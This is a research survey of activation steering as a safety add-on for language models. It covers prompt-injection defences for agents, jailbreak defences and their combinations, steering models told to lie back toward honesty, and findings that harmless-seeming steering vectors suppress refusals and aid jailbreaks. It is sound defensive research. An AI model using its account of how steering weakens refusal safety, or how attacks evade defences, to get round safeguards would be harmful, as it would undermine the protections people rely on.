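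ALTSTEER increased the share of Qwen2.5's answers that offered alternatives only from 89.8% to 90.3%. Developers can evidently train this behaviour into a model, and steering the model towards it is then largely redundant.

### Restoring honesty one token at a time

A gate can also operate on individual tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes two such methods for models whose system prompt tells them to be dishonest. Both use a classifier trained on activations from honest and dishonest answers, and they change a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One method moves the activation to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so activations farther from the boundary get a larger correction.

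Steering every token equally restored honesty about as well as either gated method, but it reduced Llama-3.3-70B's scores on all three tests of general ability. The reflection method preserved those abilities best. The fixed-target method also reduced Llama's general abilities when steering it towards honesty, because activations from neutral text often fell near or below the boundary and triggered the gate.

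The gated methods also worked beyond the prompts used to develop them. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed target and to 75.5% with reflection. In a version of Among Us, where one team must deceive the other, steering the deceivers towards honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95% and 80%, respectively. This is strong evidence that steering changed the model's behaviour, but steering also made the model worse at its assigned task.

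Activation capping (Anthropic, 2026) similarly limits how far activations can move, in this case along an "assistant axis" that separates the model's usual assistant persona from other characters.

### CounterSteer: steering everything a tool returns

CounterSteer protects agents without a gate. As the model reads text returned by a tool, CounterSteer subtracts a fixed vector from every token of that text. It does not directly change the user's instructions or the model's own words. The software only has to track which text came from a tool, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool.

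Russinovich computed a vector for each model from paired episodes that differed in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. A candidate vector had to make the model follow fewer embedded instructions when subtracted and more when added, without stopping the model from doing its tasks. One candidate separated attacks from other text cleanly but had no effect on attack success when used for steering. The addition test was uninformative for Gemma-4-31B because the undefended model already followed every injected instruction.

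In single-step tests on the five models, attack success fell from between 21% and 100% to between 0% and 17%. The results on AgentDojo's longer tasks were:

| Model | Tasks compromised | Useful work kept without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

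The last column compares each defended model with the same model without the defence. Llama completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks, and an agent that often fails at its own task may also fail at the attacker's, so Llama's low starting rate does not show that it was well defended.

The vector did more damage when the model had to reason closely about the steered text. With test questions placed inside a tool's output, gpt-oss-20b did as well as before on school mathematics, but lost 10.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 on following detailed instructions. Two random vectors of the same size reduced useful work on AgentDojo even more, which suggests that much of the loss comes from disturbing the activations in any way. Random vectors were also much worse at preventing attacks. In one comparison, 2.6% of attacks succeeded with the fitted vector and 19.1% with a random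 one.

Attackers who can adapt to a defence test it more strictly. An automated attacker with six rounds to revise its text against the defended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without the defence. Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact steering vector, and 2 of 52 attacks succeeded.

The defence was much weaker against attacks that change a detail of an action the user did request. A search over 24 attack wordings succeeded against the undefended gpt-oss-20b in all 18 test cases and against the defended model in 13. The same search succeeded in only one case against SecAlign, a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO to resist injected instructions, but SecAlign had been trained on similar wordings.

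On AgentDojo, CounterSteer and SecAlign seem to prevent mostly the same failures. With a shorter limit on the length of each response, attacks succeeded in 62 of 180 cases on the undefended model, 12 with CounterSteer and 9 with SecAlign. Every remaining failure under either defence came from a task where the user had told the model to follow instructions in the retrieved text. Russinovich tested the two as alternatives, but these results suggest that adding CounterSteer to SecAlign would prevent few of SecAlign's nine remaining failures.

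Russinovich also compared CounterSteer, which steers everything, with AGRI, which inserts a warning into the model's reasoning only when it detects a possible attack. On gpt-oss-20b, AGRI allowed fewer attacks than CounterSteer (6.2% against 9.1%) but kept less useful work (78% against 90.6%). On Qwen3-30B the result reversed, with AGRI keeping all the useful work but allowing more attacks (10.0% against 7.2%). Neither method was consistently better at blocking attacks or preserving useful work across the two models.

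### How much a safety prompt already does

Some of the benefit credited to steering may come from a prompt used with it. Zheng and colleagues' method, Self-Guard, first surrounds the user's request with reminders to be responsible. It then adds a steering vector equal to the average change these reminders cause in the model's activations. The vector therefore amplifies the effect of the prompt, much as contrasting a DPO-trained model with its reference model amplifies the effect of DPO.

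These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-14B:

| Test | No defence | Safety prompt | Safety prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 38.0% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 33.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| FORTRESS | 47.2% | 14.4% | 11.2% |

The prompt, which is only a few sentences long, accounts for most of the reduction in every row, so comparing the last column with the first would overstate the effect of steering. Steering removed more than half of the failures that remained after the prompt on HarmBench, but only about a quarter on the other two tests. The experiment does not include steering without the prompt, so how the two interact is unknown.

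Zheng and colleagues also compared Self-Guard with STAR-1, a version of the model with extra safety fine-tuning. STAR-1 had a lower attack success rate than Self-Guard on HarmBench (1.3%) but higher rates on WildJailbreak (8.9%) and FORTRESS (20.2%). The two approaches evidently have different weaknesses, so combining them is worth trying, though this has not been tested.

### CLEAR: switching trained weights on at inference time

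*CLEAR* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its developers train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to give safe responses to harmful requests. They also train a gate that reads the model's activations on the prompt and produces a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then uses the weights

original weights + g × adapter weights

CLEAR keeps the original weights fixed, but its safe behaviour comes from new training. It is therefore better described as selectively applied alignment training than as steering, and its results provide little evidence about how well an untrained vector would work.

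On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method lowered attack success on HarmBench from 32.25% to 0.50%. Leaving the adapter fully on for every prompt lowered it to zero, but worsened performance on harmless prompts more than using the gate did. GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.1% for the original model to 73.5% with the gate and 66.7% without it. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.8% to 4.8% with the gate and 6.4% without it.

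The gate did not always reduce over-refusal. With the gated adapter, Gemma-2-2B-it's refusal rate for harmless prompts doubled from 4.8% to 9.6%, while with the same kind of adapter without a gate, the rate was 4.4%. However, the gated adapter preserved more of the model's mathematical ability than the ungated one.

### Do different defences combine better than similar ones?

Luo and Han tested combinations of 15 defences against jailbreaks. Some screen the prompt, some rewrite it, and others screen the finished answer. None changes activations or output probabilities, but the results help judge whether added defences overlap. Luo and Han first tried 19 attacks on undefended models, then chose five to test the defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

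The table compares the measured reductions in attack success with those that Bliss independence predicts:

| Combination | Reductions alone | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard, on prompts | 19.2%, 54.0% | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard, on prompts | 54.0%, 79.9% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on answers | 70.8%, 67.2% | 90.4% | 81.4% |
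| Two prompt guards and two answer guards | 82.3%, 83.7% | 97.1% | 94.6% |

The first pair, a perplexity filter and PromptGuard, did better than predicted. They use different evidence, since the filter measures how improbable a prompt looks as ordinary text, while PromptGuard is a classifier trained to recognise attacks. WildGuard and GuardReasoner both judge whether content is harmful, and together they left almost twice as many successful attacks as would be expected if their failures were independent. Screening at two stages also did worse than predicted, perhaps because all four guards in that combination make similar judgements. The evidence a defence uses may therefore matter more than where it sits in the system.

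This comparison is rough because the reductions are averages over five attacks and two models, and individual prompts could show a different pattern.

The losses in answer quality from Luo and Han's guards overlapped more than the reductions in attack success. The two prompt guards reduced the quality score for ordinary answers by 7.0%, and the two answer guards reduced it by 7.4%. All four together reduced it by only 7.8%, possibly because they mostly rejected the same harmless prompts. The four guards also reduced attack success by 92% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer models. However, they rejected 8.0% and 7.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, respectively, none of which the models had rejected without the guards.

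Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, classified 28 defence methods and combinations by their effect on refusals in LLaVA-1.5, a family of models that accept both images and text. They asked the model whether it would refuse a request and recorded the probability of a refusal. Some defences raised this probability for both harmful and harmless requests, while others widened the gap in probability between the two.

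Safety fine-tuning and reminders in the system prompt mostly made models more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. On one benchmark, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model blocked from 14% to 50%, but lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 97% to 88%. Defences that rewrote or analysed the request tended to make models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Asking the model to analyse the user's intention raised the share of harmful requests it blocked to 20% and the share of harmless requests it answered to 99%.

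Combining two defences that increase refusal made the model safer but less helpful. Combining one such defence with one that works by a different mechanism made the model more likely to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. The second combination therefore balanced safety and helpfulness better, though the first suited a developer who wanted the most refusals and could accept a less helpful model.

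AdaSteer provides a similar test on a model with much more safety training. Zhao and colleagues removed each of its two adjustments in turn, which completes a factorial design for Llama-3.1:

| Adjustment | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55% | 94.4% |
| Towards answering only | 60% | 98.6% |
| Towards refusing only | 8% | 74.4% |
| Both | 8% | 97.8% |

The push towards refusing provided all of the protection but made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the push towards answering repaired that damage. The push towards answering raised the share of harmless requests answered by about 4 percentage points on its own and by 23 when added to the push towards refusing. It multiplied the odds of an answer by about 4 and 15 respectively, so its effect was larger in combination on both measures. For a model that already refuses readily, a second defence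 that recognises harmless requests may be worth more than one that adds further refusals.

### Comparisons with less trained models

Almost all these experiments measure an add-on effect without the matching stand-alone effect:

| Study | Is there a less trained comparison? |
|---|---|
| Russinovich | No; five alignment-trained models |
| Zhao and colleagues | No; three alignment-trained models |
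| Kwon and colleagues | No; alignment-trained models only |
| Zheng and colleagues | No; extra safety training is a rival, not a starting point |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Partly; one model made less honest by fine-tuning |
| *CLEAR* | Partly; a less trained model, but without CLEAR added |
| Luo and Han | Partly; lightly trained Vicuna, but averaged with GPT-3.5 |
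| Long and colleagues | Models with little safety, but no matched safer version |

The honesty experiment comes closest to a matched comparison. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice made it less honest in general, lowering its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the vector computed from the original model raised its score to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with reflection, almost the same as the original model's scores with steering.

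The fixed-target method multiplied the odds of an honest answer by about 4.5 on the damaged model and 3.7 on the original. For reflection, the factors were 3.4 and 2.7. The smaller factors on the original model would fit mild overlap between steering and alignment training, but they are weak evidence because that model's unsteered score varied by nearly 3 points between the two experiments. A model damaged by later fine-tuning also differs from one that never had alignment training.

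The CLEAR experiments on the older Alpaca family cover three of the four combinations of safety preference training and CLEAR. Alpaca-7B, which had instruction tuning but little safety training, gave harmful answers to 42% of HarmBench requests. A version with preference training for safety gave them to 22.5%, and adding CLEAR lowered this to 0.5%. There is no result for Alpaca-7B with CLEAR but without the preference training. If that were also about 0.5%, the preference training would have made no measurable difference to the final attack success rate, though it might still have affected how often the model refused harmless prompts. On the preference-trained model, CLEAR raised those refusals from 2.0% to 9.2%.

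## When steering weakens the safety training

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as getting answers in a fixed format. A steering vector used for such a purpose can make a safety-trained model give more harmful answers than it would without steering. Several groups documented the problem in 2026, and one found a way to remove much of the damage.

### Two vectors with harmless aims

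In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors a company might plausibly use. Their compliance vector, which points from refusing towards complying, came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. Their JSON vector is the average change in a model's activations when the prompt also asks for JSON, a common format for structured data.

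Both vectors worked as intended on three chat models. The compliance vector lowered Gemma-7B's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 points. But both also raised the attack success rate on HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

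On Llama-3, the compliance vector removed only two needless refusals per 100 harmless prompts. If one prompt in 100 is harmful and these rates hold, then across 10,000 prompts the vector prevents about 200 needless refusals and causes about 37 harmful answers. A developer who tested it only on harmless prompts would miss the harmful answers.

Steering also helped attackers who used jailbreaks. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a request succeeded 77% of the time on the unsteered Llama-2, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also did better against the steered model, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests, and the JSON vector added two or three successes.

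The compliance result is not very surprising, because the vector was meant to suppress refusals and the software added it to every prompt. The JSON result is more informative, because a request for a data format has no obvious connection to refusing.

### How a harmless vector can suppress refusals

A chat model's activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and its refusals seem to depend on this separation. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score w · h is above a threshold, where h is the activation and w is a direction that marks a prompt as harmful. Adding αv to h changes this score by α(w · v). If v points even partly against w, steering moves every harmful prompt towards the harmless ones, and the model stops refusing those closest to the threshold.

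Xiong and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the activations at one late layer. About 61% of harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of the map with steering by the compliance vector, and 58% with the JSON vector. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the mapping technique distorts distances and the model doesn't use the boundary drawn on the map. The JSON vector also caused fewer harmful answers than the compliance vector, even though it moved almost as many prompts across.

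The paper also reports that steering changed the output probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer, where a chat model usually commits to something like "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, here is". Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a model that has begun to help tends to continue. This may explain the JSON vector's effect, because an answer that opens with a bracket skips the usual apology.

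In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the geometric explanation on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They used CAA, introduced by Panickssery and colleagues, to compute vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, and they computed a refusal direction for each model from its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised attack success by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

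The cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction predicted these changes well. Under a jailbreak that dictates the first words of the answer, it explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors on five of the six models, but only 2% on the smallest model. The jailbreak generally succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it.

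The subject of a vector was a much poorer guide to whether it would weaken the safety training. Steering towards coordination with other AIs made the models harder to jailbreak, even though it sounds dangerous. So did a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless prompts.

Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lies along the refusal direction, but this shrank the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25% on the five larger models. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction therefore predicts the damage much better than it explains it. Refusal may also depend on other directions, or later layers may rebuild what the researchers removed. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026), even steering in random directions raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

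### Steering that passes the usual safety check

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by checking that the steered model still refuses harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that this check can be misleading. They studied specificity, meaning whether steering changes only what it should, and divided it into three parts:

- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
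- Control specificity: closely related behaviour stays as it was. For steering that reduces over-refusal, this means that the model still refuses requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity: the related behaviour also survives unusual or adversarial prompts, such as jailbreaks.

They used five methods to steer four instruction-tuned models toward less over-refusal. To protect safety, they included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples and chose the steering strength that best separated harmless prompts from harmful ones. The results below are for ordinary mean-difference vectors. The safety scores come from a classifier that rates how harmful the answers are, and higher is safer.

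| Model | Harmless but suspicious prompts answered | Safety score, plain harmful requests | Safety score, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety fell little or not at all on plain requests, but the score under jailbreaks fell by 15 to 28 points. It fell for all 20 combinations of model and method. One method first removes from the over-refusal direction whatever it shares with the direction for justified refusals, but the score still fell by 9 to 25 points.

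The contrast between plain requests and jailbreaks is partly due to the scoring scale. If the scores are roughly the shares of safe answers, steering multiplied Llama-3.1-8B's odds of a harmful answer by about 2.4 on plain requests and 3.3 under jailbreaks. The damage on plain requests looks small mainly because the model's score on them was nearly perfect before steering. The scale doesn't explain the results for Qwen and Gemma, whose odds of a harmful answer nearly doubled under jailbreaks but rose only slightly or fell on plain requests.

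Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on Qwen's activations. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, so its activations lie closer to those of harmless prompts. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless prompts therefore also makes it more willing to answer jailbreaks. The activations of plain harmful requests lie elsewhere, so adding these requests to the training examples gives little protection.

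They found a similar weakness when they steered models to favor a supplied passage over memory. The models could still answer from memory when there was no passage, but irrelevant passages led to wrong answers more often.

Gated steering reduces such side effects without eliminating them. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured how steering for one aspect of safety affected eight others, including bias, sycophancy and moral judgement. For most aims, gating gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects. But even with gating, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting or misusing the text in its prompt made the model partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements.

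### Removing the part that does the damage

As a simple remedy, Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector. In preliminary tests, the new vector did less damage to safety and remained useful.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, went further and searched for the harmful part of an existing vector. They assumed that most of the damage comes from a single direction r, which need not be the standard refusal direction. Once they have found r, they remove it from the steering vector v:

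corrected vector = v − (r · v) r

The search for r leaves the model's weights alone and works as follows:

1. Measure safety on harmful prompts, some plain and some inside one of three jailbreaks. The safety loss L_safety is positive if the corrected vector makes words of refusal, such as "cannot", less likely in the first four tokens than they are without steering. It is negative if the vector makes them more likely.
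2. Measure how well the corrected vector preserves the intended behaviour. The effect loss L_effect is the difference between the output probabilities under the corrected vector and under the original one, and it should stay below a limit εₑ.
3. Measure false refusals on harmless prompts. The loss L_false should stay below a limit ε_f, which Li and Kasneci set to zero, so that words of refusal become no more likely than without steering.
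4. Adjust r slightly to reduce the total L_safety + λₑ(L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f(L_false − ε_f).
5. Update each weight λ to max(0, λ + η(L − ε)), where η is a step size, and repeat from the first step.

The last step sets the weights automatically, so the researchers don't have to choose them by hand. If the corrected vector breaks a limit, the weight on that limit grows until the search stays within it, then shrinks once the vector is comfortably inside the limit so that the search can concentrate on safety. The procedure may not find the best possible r, but in practice it kept close to both limits.

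Li and Kasneci call the method CAST, though it has no connection with the gated method of the same name. They tested it on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives average attack success over the three vectors and seven kinds of prompt, one of them plain requests:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
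|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped only a little on two of the models, as in the earlier result. Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all the damage on Llama and left the Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The corrected vectors kept an average of 88% of the original steering effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. False refusals rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model's rate.

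The correction also worked against three automated attacks that the search had not used. For one of them, the original vectors at their highest strength raised the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-14B by 47.7 points, while the corrected vectors raised it by 1.4.

Both limits proved necessary. Li and Kasneci repeated the search for Llama's corrigibility vector without one or both of them. The figures are changes from the unsteered model, with behaviour scored from 0 to 10:

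| Vector | Attack success | Corrigibility score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 points | +1.68 | −1.8 points |
| Corrected, both limits | +1.6 points | +1.75 | −1.8 points |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 points | +1.50 | +13.2 points |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 points | −1.34 | +9.8 points |
| Neither limit | −0.7 points | −4.15 | +50.4 points |

Without either limit, the search made the model safe by making it refuse about half the harmless prompts it would otherwise have answered. This added very little safety, because the fully corrected vector had already removed most of the damage.

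The method may work less well when steering is meant to reduce refusals. On borderline harmless prompts, Llama's three original vectors had lowered false refusals by 2 to 6 points, and the correction reversed most of this improvement. Fewer false refusals are a side benefit of a corrigibility vector but the whole purpose of a compliance vector, so with a compliance vector the limit on how much of the steering effect can be lost would conflict with the safety goal. Li and Kasneci did not report testing a compliance vector.

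On Qwen2.5-7B, both adding and subtracting the corrected vectors made several jailbreaks less successful. On Llama, most jailbreaks became more successful when the original vectors were either added or subtracted at high strength. These results also don't fit the simple picture in which steering moves a model along a line towards or away from refusal, since adding and subtracting a vector would then have opposite effects. Nobody has fully explained why the correction works.

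### Limiting damage to other abilities

Safety is only one of the things that a vector can disturb. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect a model's other abilities by choosing the steered activation more carefully. Many activations have the same length as the original and the same cosine similarity with the steering direction. Their method, COAST, looks for the one that minimises

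(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activation and x the steered one. The matrix Σ records how strongly the model's activations vary together on ordinary text. A change therefore costs more along directions that the model uses heavily, and COAST takes the required step mainly through directions that it uses less. The gated methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* pursue the same goal by steering fewer tokens.

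For the same steering success, COAST preserved up to 20 points more accuracy on general tests than ordinary vector addition. Most of this advantage probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed, because a plain rotation towards the steering direction, which also does this, did almost as well, with average accuracy within half a point of COAST's on all four models.

COAST is not a safety measure in its present form. Nguyen and colleagues steered the models towards answering harmful requests and counted a higher attack success rate as better steering, so their tests show that a jailbroken model can stay competent. The formula allows extra weight on chosen directions, which a developer could in principle use to penalize changes along the refusal directions, but the experiments did not test this.

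### Why a test on a base model could miss the damage

The experiments with compliance, JSON and behaviour vectors all used chat models, so they measure the effect of steering on top of safety training but not its effect alone. The proposed mechanism still implies a strong interaction between steering and safety training, because these vectors cause harm by suppressing refusals, and a base model has few refusals to suppress.

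Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, show how much protection a model could lose if its safety training were weakened. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. Attack success on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, fell from 33–72% to 0–4%.

Some of the base models' remaining safe answers were probably not refusals. Some of the jailbreaks hide the request in a simple code, and a model that can't read the code gives a useless answer that counts as safe. A JSON vector might therefore leave a base model's attack success near 60% while raising a chat model's from 0% to 11.5%. Someone who tested the vector only on the base model would conclude it was harmless.

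This prediction depends on the mechanism, not just the starting rates. The compliance vector multiplied Llama-3's odds of a harmful answer by about 31. If it did the same to a base model that starts at 60%, the rate would rise to about 98%, and testing the base model would reveal the danger. The damage would stay hidden only if the base model has no refusals for the vector to act on. Steering a base model and its chat version with the same harmless vector would show which is true.

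The effect of steering also depends on the type of safety training. When Nguyen, Dras and Naseem steered the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal, over-refusal fell from 31.2% to 20.4% and attack success rose only marginally. This model had learned to refuse so readily that it could probably become more willing to answer and still refuse most harmful requests. Steering towards refusal reduced attack success by 18.8 points on a version of Gemma that had learned to reason about safety before answering, but by only 8 points on an ordinary instruction-tuned version. The same vector may therefore be safe before a new round of training and unsafe afterwards.

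## Designing an add-on trial for a safety method

Adding a steering vector to a trained model is much like adding a drug to a standard treatment. Medical researchers have tested add-on drugs for decades. Most of their methods also apply to language models, and some are much easier to use on a model than on people.

### Add-on and factorial trials in medicine

In an add-on trial, every patient gets the standard treatment. Half of them, chosen at random, also get the new drug, and the rest get a placebo. Researchers commonly test drugs for cancer, epilepsy and heart failure this way, according to ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups.

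Three of the guideline's remarks also apply to safety methods. An add-on trial is useful only if the standard treatment leaves some patients unwell. A good result shows only that the combination works, and the new drug might need a different dose on its own. Add-on trials also tend to succeed only when the two treatments work through different mechanisms. Contrasting a DPO-trained model with its own reference model doesn't add a different mechanism, because it adds more of what training taught.

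An add-on trial shows whether a new drug is worth adding to an old one. It can't show whether the new drug duplicates the old one, because everyone in the trial takes the old one. Testing for duplication requires a factorial trial, in which one group takes only the old drug, one only the new drug, one both and one neither. ICH E10 gives the example of a factorial trial which found that aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, had independent, additive effects in preventing deaths after a heart attack.

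The FDA's draft guidance *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) separates the two questions. It covers new combinations, for which a company has to show that each drug contributes, and explicitly excludes trials that compare an approved drug with the same drug plus a new one. For new combinations, it "highly" recommends a randomised factorial trial where feasible, and suggests three groups instead of four if one of the drugs does nothing by itself.

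Steering a chat model is like the case the FDA left out, because the developer has already decided to keep the alignment training. An add-on trial is enough to decide whether to turn on the steering vector, but showing that steering and training complement each other requires the factorial trial.

Even a factorial trial can fail to show what a safety method adds to training if researchers analyse it in the usual way. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* describes the standard analysis, which compares everyone who got a drug with everyone who didn't and assumes that the drugs don't interact. This lets researchers test two drugs on one group of patients. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, cite a review of 44 factorial trials in which 82% were designed to do this and only 18%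 mainly studied interactions. In the invented example where steering lowered attack success by 20 points without training and by 5 with it, the standard analysis would give a reduction of 12.5 points, which is wrong for both the trained and the untrained model.

Cancer researchers often avoid the full factorial design. Friends of Cancer Research's *Assessing Contribution of Effect (COE) in Oncology Combination Therapies* (2025) lists the reasons: the trial needs more patients, takes longer, and may assign some people to a treatment that doctors expect to be worse. In a trial of an AI safety method, leaving a copy of the model without safety training in a laboratory harms no one, and the main obstacles are computing costs and finding a suitable model to compare.

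### Choosing the two models

A raw base model is a poor choice for the arm without alignment training. It may give few harmful answers only because it gives few proper answers at all. Patients in a placebo group usually still get some treatment. ICH E10 points out that cancer patients on a placebo get painkillers and other supportive care. Similarly, the model in this arm can be instruction-tuned so that it gives proper answers.

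The cleanest comparison starts from one instruction-tuned checkpoint and continues training in two ways, once with the full preference data and once with the same data minus the safety examples. Both models can follow instructions, and they differ mainly in their safety training. Comparing the checkpoints before and after one stage of an open training run, such as Olmo-3's, requires no new training. But a stage usually changes more than safety, so any interaction with the safety method can be attributed only to the stage as a whole.

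One pair of checkpoints is also only one example of alignment training. A second training run with a different random seed might interact with steering differently, and testing more prompts would not reveal this. Researchers who have the resources should retrain a small model several times.

Researchers also have to decide which vector to use in which model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports swapping vectors for mathematical reasoning between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The swapped vectors kept only 28% to 38% of the gain each model got from its own vector. Using one vector in both arms would therefore favour the model it came from. It is fairer to recompute the vector for each checkpoint with the same examples and recipe, and to report doing so. A developer who hopes to reuse an old vector after retraining can test it as an extra arm.

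Some vectors can't be recomputed, such as AdaSteer's on a model that never refuses. In that case, researchers can't measure the stand-alone effect and can run at most three arms.

### Tuning every arm equally

Under ICH E10, researchers consider whether a treatment looks weak because the dose was too low, or harmful because it was too high. For a steering vector, the dose is its strength, though the choice of layer also matters. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) looked for a shortcut to the right strength by comparing the gap between activations on positive and negative examples with how well steering worked. It found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours, so researchers have to find the strength by experiment.

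Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings in every arm, on the same tuning prompts, with the same rule for choosing the best one. If researchers tune a vector carefully on the chat model and copy its strength to the less trained model, they will probably underestimate the stand-alone effect and may therefore miss real overlap.

Picking the best of many settings also produces gains by luck. Suppose a vector has no effect on a model that answers 10% of attacks harmfully. If researchers try 20 settings on 200 fresh prompts each, the lowest measured rate will average about 6%. Researchers can avoid this error by fixing the chosen setting and testing it on new prompts. Raj did this, and his vectors shifted behaviour by an average of 0.125 on the first set of questions and 0.124 on the second, so luck played little part in his choices.

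### Sham vectors and simple rivals

Adding a vector disturbs a model's activations whatever the vector's direction, so the equivalent of a placebo is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. One random vector isn't enough, because another might behave differently. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes using five random, length-matched vectors, kept fixed throughout the experiment. The main results hardly depended on which of the five was used for comparison.

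Sham vectors often do little harm. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane, and rotating them within a completely random plane had little or no effect on five of six models. But random vectors have weakened the safety training of some models and made Russinovich's agents less useful.

Placebos in medicine can also have effects of their own. ICH E10 mentions placebo skin creams that do some good by themselves, and advises adding an untreated group if the placebo might do harm. A steering trial likewise needs the unmodified model, the sham and the real vector. Suppose the unmodified model answers 5% of attacks harmfully, the sham raises this to 10%, and the real vector leaves it at 5%. Steering would seem to halve the rate if it were compared only with the sham, but it would be no improvement on the unmodified model.

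Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so Raj also used two stricter shams. He built one from the same examples as the real vector, but randomly swapped which answer counted as showing the behaviour. The other was a random vector scaled to change the output probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. All three kinds of sham had average effects near zero.

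*SteerCheck* (2026) found that random vectors had, on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect when matched to it on how much they disturbed unrelated output. Shuffling the examples often left much of the original direction intact, with about a quarter of the shuffled vectors having a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more with the real one. Comparing a real vector with a shuffled one may therefore understate how well the real vector works.

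A sham shows whether the vector's direction matters, but an operator also needs to know whether something simpler would work as well. The trial should include a short safety prompt and a change in temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and both should be tuned with as much effort as the vector. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a prompt of a few sentences accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. Many operators will use a safety prompt anyway, so an arm with both the prompt and the vector is worth adding.

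One of the comparison methods should already be known to work on the test. If the vector has no effect on the trained model, the vector may be useless, or the test may be unable to detect an improvement. ICH E10 calls a trial's ability to detect a real effect "assay sensitivity" and recommends checking it with a third group that gets an established drug. If the established method shows no gain either, the trial isn't evidence against the vector.

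### Limits on over-refusal and lost ability

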